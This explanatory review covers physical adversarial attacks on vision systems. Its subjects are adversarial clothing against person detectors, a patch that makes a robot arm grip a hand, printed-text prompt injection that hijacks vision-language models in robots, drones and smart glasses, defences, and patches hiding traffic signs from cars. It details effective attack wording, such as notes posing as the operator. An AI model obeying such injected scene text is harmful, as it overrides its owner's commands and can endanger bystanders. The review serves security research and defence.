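The clothes transferred to the physical world far better than the early T-shirts. The rendered figures were still a poor guide to how well each detector would resist the real clothes, because between the rendered and real tests the figure fell by 28 percentage points for Deformable DETR and by 4 for YOLOX. The results don't include ordinary clothes filmed in the same way, so the high camera position may have caused some of the misses.

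Zhou and colleagues also found that YOLOv3 missed the person in every frame of 73.6% of the rendered videos, but only 39.6% of the real ones (19 out of 48). If the wearer had an independent 86.2% chance of going undetected in each frame, they would stay hidden for 180 frames in about one in 400 billion videos. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain videos, perhaps those from unfavourable directions, so whether a wearer stays hidden throughout may depend on the direction they approach from.

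Each part of the method contributed to the result. Without the hat, the clothes hid the wearer in 61.7% of frames, and the researchers attribute the drop to the importance of the head in recognising people. Without the cloth simulation, the clothes hid the wearer in 56.6% of frames, and throughout only one of 48 videos.

The highest success rate for worn clothes comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. Two actors turned in circles in a patterned shirt and trousers, and Faster R-CNN missed them in 96.06% of the frames. The researchers had full access to this detector and had computed the pattern on several versions of it. Their definition of success was also more generous than Zhou's. A box counted as a detection only if its confidence and its overlap with the person were both above 0.5. A box around only the wearer's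 legs might have an overlap of 0.4, so the attack would count as a success even though a guard watching the screen would know that somebody was there. In Zhou's renderings, raising the overlap limit from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the success rate from 87.3% to 96.3% for the same clothes.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, aimed for clothes that also look like ordinary camouflage. Their program designs 76 small tiles and chooses how to arrange them on a shirt and trousers. The headline success rate of 86.2% is an average across detectors in rendered images, and its match with Zhou's figure for worn clothes is a coincidence. Against YOLOv5, the rendered clothes scored 97.5%, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage. A small patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues scored 12.6%, no better than the random camouflage. The same renderings show why distance needs a control:

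| Distance in the rendering | AdvTiles | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 95.9% | 16.8% |
| 6 metres | 93.0% | 30.1% |
| 9 metres | 60.8% | 32.2% |

At 9 metres, the detector missed nearly a third of people in random camouflage. The computed pattern raised the miss rate by 29 percentage points at that distance, compared with 79 at 3 metres.

Wang and colleagues also made the clothes and filmed people wearing them. They report success rates above 90% from most directions and say ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main text doesn't give the number of wearers or frames behind these figures, so they are weaker evidence than Zhou's.

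Tests on current detectors are mostly digital. *AdvTiles* includes YOLOv13, from 2025, and YOLO26, from 2026, but the published figures for both come from renderings. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 scored 63.2% against YOLO26. Among the trials of worn clothes that give both a detector and a success rate, the newest detector is YOLOv9, from 2024, in a study of heat cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers wore three kinds of clothing, and YOLOv9 missed them at these rates:

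| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | 80.11% | 76.85% |
| Random pattern | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Ordinary clothing | 7.12% | 8.38% |

The random pattern hid people about three times as often as ordinary clothing did, so even a random arrangement of warm and cold areas has some effect in heat images. The computed pattern did far better, though its success dropped quickly beyond 8 metres.

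Some systems combine a heat camera with an ordinary one, which should make hiding harder. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes designed to fool both. The researchers filmed five volunteers in 116 videos and took 5,220 pairs of images from them. The comparison groups wore ordinary or random-pattern clothing or held an older kind of patch. The adversarial clothes evaded several detectors that combine the two cameras.

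### Tests with weaker results

Nearly all of these figures come from the people who designed the clothes. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) instead tested a patch made with Lee and Kolter's existing method, which is meant to suppress the detection of everything around the patch. They printed it on ordinary paper and placed it in a fixed indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They generated the patch for the YOLOv3 detector and tested it on the same model.

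The patch failed under some kinds of light. When the researchers lit the scene with a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 had a mean average precision of 0.4 despite the patch. When they reproduced that light digitally, as closely as they could, the digital patch cut the figure to 0.14, so an attacker who relied on the digital test would have badly overestimated the patch. In the real scene, the patch worked poorly under hues from blue to magenta, but changing the hue made only a slight difference in the digital version.

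Bright light had a similar effect. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure time so they could overexpose the picture. Once the brightest areas turned pure white, YOLOv3 detected objects as well as it did without the patch. Changing the brightness digitally did not have this effect. The patch still worked when tilted by up to 40 degrees, but not when twisted by more than 20. It also had to be large and close to its target, and in a digital test it stopped working about 400 pixels from the tennis racket.

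The study used only one scene, a patch design from 2019 and a detector from 2018, and nobody wore the patch. Many cameras adjust their exposure automatically, which would prevent some of the overexposure. The results therefore don't directly contradict the clothing trials. A sheet of paper beside a tennis racket has to influence the detector from a distance, while a patterned shirt and trousers cover most of the wearer.

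Differences in test conditions can explain much of the remaining disagreement. Most clothing trials use roughly the distances, angles and lighting that the pattern was designed for, while Schack's group deliberately tested outside them. *DePatch* (2024) likewise found that earlier patches for hiding people became much less effective under simulated physical changes. A garment that hides its wearer in 90% of frames at 3 metres in ordinary light can therefore be almost useless across a car park at night.

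A design's score also depends on the test. Both Zhou's and Wang's groups rendered AdvCaT, a 2023 camouflage design, to compare it with their own. It scored 40.8% in Zhou's test, which used YOLOv3 and raised cameras, and 73.6% in Wang's, which used YOLOv5 and a different range of views. Each group's own design beat it easily, but each group had also chosen the test conditions. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that evaluation of physical attacks remains limited and calls for more systematic tests based on whole scenes.

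Against a real camera, the clothes' usefulness depends on how long the wearer spends in the conditions where they work. Suppose a man walks along a corridor towards a camera, from 15 metres away to 2 metres, at 1.3 metres per second. If his shirt works only within 5 metres, it hides him for the last 2.3 seconds of a 10-second walk, after the detector has had more than 7 seconds to find him. The shirt could have a 95% success rate in a trial at 2 metres and still fail on every such walk.

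### A patch that misdirects a robot arm

In the trial closest to robotics, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, used a patch to make an industrial robot arm grip a person's hand, rather than to hide the person. The arm, a UR10e designed to work close to people, was meant to take a card that somebody held out. A camera on the gripper sent pictures to a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cards. The arm followed the card as it moved and closed the gripper once the card's position had been stable for 2 seconds.

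The patch was on the card and was meant to make the detector miss the card and report the hand as a card instead. The attacker needed to know the detector's internals and how the software turned detections into commands, and had to be able to put a patch on the card, but couldn't change the robot's program. The software ignored low-confidence detections and waited for a steady position, so the search for a patch aimed for confident detections in one fixed place.

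The researchers ran 40 trials. In 20, the patch was meant only to disrupt the robot, and it succeeded 18 times. In the other 20, it was meant to direct the gripper to the hand. The gripper hit the hand 5 times, and in the other 15 trials it closed somewhere else and missed the card. Results on screen were similar, with the first kind of patch working in all 30 test images and the second in 7. Unlike most of the clothing trials, this experiment measured what the machine did, and it shows that a printed patch can cause a physical error in a working robot.

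In some trials the robot failed even though the detector had drawn the box correctly. Jia and colleagues think the patch made the reported position jump around, so the software never received a position steady enough to act on. This would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a robot from working.

The arm's 14 built-in safety functions, including limits on speed and force, protected the volunteers from serious injury but didn't prevent the gripper from closing on a hand. The detector could detect only one kind of object, the card, so the software couldn't recognise a hand in the gripper's path. The researchers say that a separate hand-detection filter might make the attack less effective. They also note that the patch looked unusual and was easy for a person to notice.

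## Trials of printed words on robots that use vision-language models

If the robot arm in the last trial had used a vision-language model (VLM), the attacker could have tried a written note instead of a patch. Such a model has to interpret words, because a robot that ignored a "wet floor" sign or the name on a door would be much less useful.

Printed words can mislead the model when it takes them as evidence or as an instruction. A false label on a jar may make the model misname the contents, while a note with the instruction to throw the jar away competes with the owner's orders.

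In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that printed words can make a model mislabel an object. They put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with phrases, classified the apple as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. CLIP could only choose a label, so the experiment did not test command hijacking, in which printed words change the action that a robot's model chooses.

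### Signs that change a robot's decision

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested command hijacking on three tasks. The team, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, presented the work at SaTML 2026, a conference on secure machine learning. In the first task, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two rooftops, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded one. In the second, a driving program called DriveLM asked a VLM a series of questions about six camera pictures and then chose an action, such as braking for pedestrians. In the third, a drone program called CloudTrack searched for a missing police car, using an ordinary detector to find cars and a VLM to check whether each one matched the description. The attacker put false police markings on a civilian car.

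The researchers used GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 commercial model, and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. They assumed an attacker who can't inspect the model but can send it pictures and knows the instructions the robot's developer gave it. A second language model proposed short phrases. The attack program put each phrase on several pictures, recorded how often it worked and fed the results back to the second model, which produced a list of about ten phrases. The program then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours. It tried a batch of combinations, kept the most successful and drew the next batch mostly from similar ones.

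The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's chosen answer on pictures that the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The columns without a sign matter most for InternVL, which gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving pictures even when there was no sign. Adding the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points. A program inserted all these signs into the pictures, and the drone scenes came from simulators. In a simulated flight, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but it chose the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

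#### Wording, colour and the comparison with SceneTAP

Burbano and colleagues compared their method, CHAI, with SceneTAP, an earlier method that uses a VLM to plan the words and their position for a single picture. With GPT-4o, on the pictures used to design the signs, CHAI succeeded in 72.75% of landing attempts and SceneTAP in 6.25%. In searches, the rates were 92% and 77%. SceneTAP was built to cause wrong answers about a picture and doesn't revise a phrase that fails, so the comparison mainly shows the value of repeated trial and error.

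Designing a sign for one exact view can make it less effective from others. When the researchers used CHAI to do this for the landing task, the attack's success rate rose to 84.35% on the original pictures but fell to 48.44% on new ones. A sign designed on many views would therefore work better for an attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be.

Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen colours with poor wording succeeded 6.3% of the time, while phrases from the list in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. The full search reached 72.75%. The 25.5% seems to be an average over all the phrases on the list, so some of the full search's gain may come from picking the best phrase. Alvaro Cardenas, who led the team, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* that researchers don't yet understand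 why these models respond as they do.

The team also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task, using a different open model, LLaVA-1.6, whose internals they could inspect. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but a rooftop sign with a few words is more practical than a pattern that fills most of the camera's view.

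#### Printed signs and a small robot car

For the physical trial, the researchers parked one small robot vehicle in front of another in a university corridor. The second vehicle's VLM should have ordered it to stop. The researchers printed signs that encouraged the second vehicle to go ahead, and put them either on the parked vehicle or beside it. They varied the lighting and the positions, and photographed each scene with the robot's camera.

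| Model | No sign | Sign on the parked vehicle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

These figures seem to count the model's commands for each photograph, not collisions. GPT-4o's explanations show that the sign didn't hide anything. One mentions the vehicle ahead and the risk of a crash, then interprets the sign as meaning that it is safe to proceed. The sign led to a dangerous command partly by acting as false evidence of safety.

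### When the attacker doesn't know the question

A passer-by usually can't find out what somebody has asked a robot to do. Ling, Hu and colleagues therefore designed printed text meant to work whatever the request was (*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, January 2026). They noticed that models were more likely to follow printed orders that addressed them by name. The attacker needs to know that name but doesn't need to query the robot.

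The method generates about 100 candidate texts and tests how reliably another VLM can read each one in pictures of the scene. It picks the most readable text, then uses CLIP to estimate which part of the scene the model will attend to most. In one physical test, the success rate ranged from 70% to 87% as the same object was moved between three places.

The study covered ten models, mostly from 2024. In two simulators, the attack usually succeeded more than 70% of the time, but only 16% to 35% of the time against Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers then put printed text in front of a robot vehicle with a camera as it navigated indoors and outdoors. The attack succeeded 80% of the time against a version of Llama 3.2 and 92% to 98% of the time against the other five models tested.

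An attack counted as successful if the answer contained a target word from the printed text, so a model that only quoted the text while describing the scene could count as hijacked. The main results also don't show how often the target word appeared without the printed text, which matters because "stop" was one of the robot's normal commands.

The tests of distance are more informative, because they compare like with like:

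| Distance | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 93% | 99% | 81% |
| 3 metres | 82% | 89% | 50% |
| 5 metres | 36% | 28% | 5% |

Ten volunteers rated the text at 5 metres as hard to read, so people and models had trouble at about the same distance. Larger letters should extend the range. Steep angles affected the models more than the volunteers. With the camera 60 degrees to one side, GPT-4o followed the text 12% of the time, down from 93%, although the volunteers could still read it fairly well. Darkness made little difference, and GPT-4o followed the text 95% of the time at night.

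The language of the text mattered for some models. GPT-4o followed English text in 95% of trials and Chinese, French or Spanish text in 87% or 88%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rate dropped from 98% in English to between 19% and 24% in the other languages.

### Notes on a robot arm's table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues found a much lower figure for GPT-4o in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (August 2026). They photographed a robot arm's table, which held plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. The VLM had to plan how to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. An attack counted as successful only if the planned item and basket both matched the note. The study measured only plans, because the arm never moved.

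The researchers tested three models with 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting, using three table layouts and three wordings of the owner's command. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never produced a wrong plan of this kind, so the content of the notes caused the errors.

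The notes behind these averages varied widely in how often they worked. Notes that looked like ordinary labels for a basket or drop-off point never worked. Notes written as if they came from the operator, the control system or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. The most effective note averaged 80% across all three models. Much of the gap between the studies arises because Ling and colleagues selected their best text before testing it, while Samarakoon's group averaged the results of effective and ineffective notes.

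Some attacks worked more often when the owner gave a more detailed command. Notes that proposed a new sorting rule never worked when the owner only named the blue basket, but they worked in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o when the owner spelled out the whole sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation, and the researchers conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the required format put the explanation after the choice of basket, and a model's explanation may have little to do with how it made the choice. The researchers also attribute Qwen's resistance to ignoring text, but their figures suggest that Qwen also resisted by reading the note and rejecting it. Qwen explicitly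 rejected the note in about 345 trials and followed it in 90, while GPT-4o rejected it in about 147 and followed it in 486.

### Smart glasses and larger models

Smart glasses use the same kind of model, but a person acts on the advice. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 12 VLMs on six kinds of attack. Three interfered with decisions by making the model refuse to describe a scene, point to the wrong exit or miss a hazard such as stairs. The other three made it use offensive language or describe a person or event unfairly.

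The researchers first added text to 600 digital images, then printed it and took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses. Their test was stricter than Ling's in one respect, because a wrong direction counted only if the model didn't attribute it to the printed text. They summarise the highest success rates as 96% for digital images and 60% in real settings, but some single tasks had higher rates. In photographs taken in good light within 2 metres, the attacks meant to make Qwen3-VL-235B refuse, give the wrong exit or miss a hazard succeeded every time. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests only 26 photographs per task. GPT-4o missed the hazard in 61.5% of the photographs but never gave the wrong exit.

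The researchers report that larger models generally did worse. Comparing models from the same maker supports this. These are the success rates with printed text 1 metre away:

| Smaller model | Rate | Larger model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.9% | GPT-4o | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7.1% | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 28.6% | Qwen3-VL 235B | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% |

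A larger model can be more vulnerable because it reads small or tilted text better and follows instructions more reliably. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) also found that success rose with model size, and attributed this to better instruction-following. *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024) examined the link with reading accuracy, but concluded that other factors must matter too. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4o mini giving the wrong exit in 26.9% of the glasses photographs while the larger GPT-4o never did. Training a model to distrust text in pictures could also outweigh the effect of size.

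### Tests on newer models

The newest models in these trials are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested them in September on pictures of documents, so the results apply to robots only indirectly. The user asked an ordinary question about each document, and the attacker could change only the picture. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to issue an exact command to another program, which is fairly close to commanding a robot. In the other, the attacker wanted it to reveal private information it had been instructed to protect.

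Four earlier methods did badly. Three used computed changes to the pixels, and the fourth wrote a plain request into the picture. Chen and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the text repeatedly, guided by the target model's responses. Their text dictated the start of the target model's answer instead of arguing for a change of task.

| Model | Command, best earlier method | Command, new method | Private data, best earlier method | Private data, new method |
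|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 0% | 99% |

The newer models could therefore usually ignore a simple written request but could not resist a persistent attacker. A version of Qwen3-VL-32B, the model that resisted most of the notes on the robot arm's table, issued the attacker's command in 100% of cases under the new method. Its low score in the robot study may be due more to the 20 notes used than to the model's ability to resist attacks.

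The new method takes up to 1,600 attempts per picture. Somebody with a cardboard sign can't test it on a passing robot that many times, but could test it beforehand on the same commercial model or a similar one. When the researchers reused text designed for Claude Opus 4.7, it worked on GPT-5.5 in 20% of cases and on Gemini in 39%. When they reused text on a different document with a different question, it worked in 30% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini.

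Position would be another problem for a physical attacker, because a robot's camera moves and a printed sign won't stay in the best part of the picture. The researchers put their text at the top of each document. When the text was in the centre instead, its success rate fell from 47% to 0% with GPT-5.5 and to 18% with Claude. Faint text also failed on these two models.

Words also clearly work better than computed noise when the attacker wants a specific result. *VisInject* (2026) tested nearly invisible noise meant to make VLMs produce a chosen phrase, and found only 19 complete or partial successes in 6,615 comparisons.

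Nobody seems to have published a trial of printed signs on a moving robot that uses one of the strongest models of late 2026. The highest success rates on robot vehicles come from tests of models that were already one or two years old. The *Repeat-After-Me* results suggest that a crude sign would now fail more often, but a carefully tested one might still work.

### Can a QR code carry the instruction?

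A VLM can recognise a QR code in a camera picture without being able to decode it. The code can therefore deliver an instruction only if another program decodes it and passes the text to the model. This might happen on a delivery robot that scans labels, or on a robot whose model can run a decoding program itself.

The decoded sentence would then reach the model as ordinary text, and distance, tilt or poor light wouldn't alter it as long as the scanner could still read the code. Bystanders couldn't read the instruction as they could on a printed sign. A filter that covers printed letters would probably leave the code uncovered. No one seems to have published a test of an instruction encoded this way on a robot, so its success rate is unknown.

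A designer can remove most of this risk by limiting what the scanner passes on. If a warehouse robot needs only a parcel number, its software can reject anything that isn't a string of digits.

### Defences against printed instructions

The simplest defence is a warning in the robot's own instructions to ignore text in the scene. A designer can also show the finished plan to the model a second time and ask whether it matches the owner's command, or use text-recognition software to find and cover all writing before the model gets the picture. Samarakoon and colleagues measured how often their notes still worked with each of these:

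| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences reduced the models' success with the harmless note on the table, but sorting plastic fruit doesn't require reading. Covering all text would stop a robot from finding a medicine by its label, and the second check needs another call to the model for every plan.

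Selective covering is meant to keep useful text readable. Li and colleagues used a language model to score how much each piece of writing resembled a malicious instruction, then blurred the pieces that scored high. For Qwen3-VL-235B, this cut wrong exits from 100% to 11.5% and missed hazards from 100% to 15.3%. They expect little harm to normal use, but warn that too much blurring could remove useful information. A second defence compared the model's internal processing of the original and blurred pictures. In the exit test on Llama 3.2 11B, it lowered the attack's success from 34.6% to 7.6%, the same as blurring alone.

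Ling and colleagues also compared strict and selective versions of warnings and text covering. The selective versions let more attacks through, partly because a harmful instruction needn't contain suspicious words. Choosing a defence is no easier with newer models. The table shows how often Chen and colleagues' commands still worked after the team added a defence.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
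|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to obey only the user's requests for commands | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Shrinking the picture and enlarging it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding a transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

They had designed the attacks without these defences in place, so an attacker who knew about a defence would probably do better. Shrinking a picture to blur it would also make genuine signs harder to read.

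A robot also needs to obey some signs. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, describe a sign that directs a car to turn right. The sign is helpful if the road ahead is blocked, irrelevant if it points to a car park, and dangerous if somebody has placed it beside a cliff. The words are the same each time, so a filter that checks only the words can't distinguish these cases.

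Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, with both helpful and misleading signs. The models often ignored text they could read, and those with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones. Six existing defences blocked too many helpful signs. The researchers' own defence separates describing the scene from making the decision, so the system can judge whether a sign fits its surroundings. It preserved more than 95% of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

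Checking who wrote a sign could work in a home or warehouse with a known group of users. Burbano and colleagues point out that it fails on public roads, where a driverless car may have to follow instructions from an unfamiliar roadworker. They argue that a robot should check whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task. Equipment that doesn't read text can help with part of this check. In the corridor trial, a distance sensor that stopped the car before any obstacle would have prevented a crash regardless of the model's output, but it couldn't have helped CloudTrack identify the police car.

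## Measurements on commercial cars and drones

Commercial cars and drones combine their recognition models with other software and equipment, such as the distance sensor that would have stopped the robot car in the corridor trial. A pattern that fools the model in one frame makes the machine do something wrong only if these other parts fail to prevent it.

Tracking software links detections from frame to frame, so it can keep a pedestrian on record for a second or two after the detector misses them. A second sensor may also detect the same object. Lidar, for example, measures distances with laser pulses, so it records a person's shape whatever is printed on their shirt. Planning software then determines whether the object matters. A car that misses a van parked well away from the road will drive no differently. Fooling the recognition model alone is called model-level success, and fooling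 the whole machine is called system-level success.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect once tracking, planning and control were included.

### One decision from many frames

In an invented example, a car's camera records 50 frames as the car approaches a stop sign. A patch on the sign hides it from the detector in 95% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance that the sign stays hidden in all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. Farther on, the detector mistakes an attacker's board for a stop sign in only 5% of frames. The chance that this happens at least once in 50 frames is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. If the car acts on a single detection, the board is much more likely to fool it than the patch is.

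Real frames are correlated, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view in the same light. This changes both numbers:

| Relation between the 50 frames | Real sign hidden throughout | False sign accepted at least once |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| Ten groups of five, with the same result within each group | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| Same result in all 50 | 95% | 5% |

An approaching car is probably somewhere between the extremes, since the sign gradually grows in the picture.

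The car's rule for accepting a sign matters just as much. Requiring several detections in a row guards against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. If the software needs three and frames are independent, it accepts the false sign only about 0.6% of the time, but the patch keeps it from accepting the real sign about 99.4% of the time.

### Traffic signs and four commercial cars

Many new cars use a camera behind the windscreen to read traffic signs, which they show on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether published attacks could hide signs from four of these cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They presented the work at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025.

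The researchers tested four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, or which result belonged to which car. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limits, and Car 2 recognised both.

Wang and colleagues chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three published methods that had already hidden physical signs from models they weren't computed on. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three. On the models used in the original studies, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the later failures. The team couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they computed each attack on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.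 This gave six patches for the stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign.

They put the signs on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons and drove each car towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the dashboard didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit. The cars displayed every unaltered sign correctly. The researchers tried each combination of patch and car three times:

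| Car and sign | Patches that hid the sign |
|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 |

The two successful patches worked in all three runs. One used RP2 with Faster R-CNN, and the other used SIB with YOLOv5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original studies reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models.

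The original results also predicted poorly which attack would work. RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its own study, yet one version hid the stop sign from Car 2 on every run. FTE had transferred 89.8% of the time and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it hid nothing from these four cars.

Three runs are too few to measure any single combination well, since a patch that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The failures are stronger evidence when taken together. If each of the 28 unsuccessful combinations worked 10% of the time, the chance of all 84 runs failing would be only about 1 in 7,000.

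Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because it counts the sales of all five possible brands and assumes that one model represents each brand. Car 2's two functions responded differently to the same methods, so a result for one function may not apply even to another function of the same car.

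### Signs that stay in memory

The researchers noticed that the dashboards didn't just show what the camera was detecting at that moment. To investigate, they parked each car, held up a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been.

Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded in every run as if the sign were still there, while Car 1 never did. A speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the sign's location, and Car 2 kept displaying the stop sign until it passed that point. Ordinary tracking software usually keeps a lost object for no more than about 3 seconds, but Cars 2, 3 and 4 apparently store a sign's type and location until they have passed it, however long that takes. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

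It makes hiding a sign much harder, because the patch has to work at every point where the car could detect and store the sign. A false sign has to work only once. The researchers express this in two formulas:

Hiding: SysHA = Π *hᵢ*^(*m*/*n*)

False sign: SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − *aᵢ*)^(*m*/*n*)

Π denotes the product of the terms for all *n* stretches of the approach. In stretch *i*, *hᵢ* is the share of frames in which the patch hides the real sign, and *aᵢ* is the share in which the detector accepts the false one. The number of chances to store a sign is *m* = *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance from which the car can detect it, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest time the car needs to store it.

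Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres, drives at 10 metres per second and needs half a second to store the sign. It travels 5 metres in that time, so it has six chances to store the sign. If the researchers also measured the patch's success rate over six 5-metre stretches, *m*/*n* is 1 and they multiply the six rates.

In outdoor tests, a printed RP2 patch had success rates of 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%, from the nearest stretch to the farthest, against the model it was computed for. These rates average 56.8%, but the chance of succeeding in all six stretches is only about 0.65% if the stretches are independent. The published system-level figure is higher, at 6.6%, because it averages over several speeds and storage times, some of which give the car fewer chances to detect the object.

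The team also tried the attacks on six other research models:

| Attack | Own model, average per frame | Own model, system level | Other models, average per frame | Other models, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE did better at system level on the unfamiliar models than on their own, even though they hid the sign in fewer frames. This is probably because each often failed at certain distances on its own model. FTE, for example, hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A patch that works moderately well at every distance can be better for hiding a sign than one that works very well at most distances but fails at one.

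#### False signs

The formulas can reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB also has a version that creates a false stop sign. On SIB's own model, the false-sign version succeeded in about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its system-level score was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. On the six other models, the false-sign version scored 64.2% and the hiding version 12.4%.

Wang and colleagues prove that a false sign always scores at least as high as hiding a sign when the per-frame success rates are equal. With a 50% rate and five chances, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and a false sign 96.9%. More elaborate designs for false signs may therefore add little. One design meant to work at both long and short range raised the average per-frame rate by 22%, but the system-level score rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

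The outcome of an attack that changes one speed limit into another is harder to predict. If the car keeps the first limit it stores, the patch has to work from far away. If later detections replace earlier ones, the result depends on what the car detects just before it reaches the sign.

#### Limits of the memory explanation

The formulas treat each chance as independent, so they have the same problem as the 50-frame example. The true storage time is also unknown, because 1 second was the shortest display the researchers tried. The false-sign scores come from research models. The car trials covered only hiding, so they don't show how easily a false sign would fool these cars.

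Memory can't explain all the results on the four cars either. Car 1 didn't store signs in this way, yet it resisted all six patches. Car 2 did store them and was the only car that any patch fooled. Wang and colleagues describe memory as a potential major factor. They suggest that manufacturers may also tune their detectors differently for each type of sign, or use older models because new ones take a long time to reach production. Stored maps can't explain why the patches failed, since no map would have included temporary signs on a car park roof.

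### Drones that follow a person

A longer approach gives a car more chances to detect a sign, but a longer flight can help someone mislead a drone. *FlyTrap*, a study by Xie, Fakih and colleagues presented at NDSS in February 2026, used a patterned umbrella to pull drones towards the person they were following.

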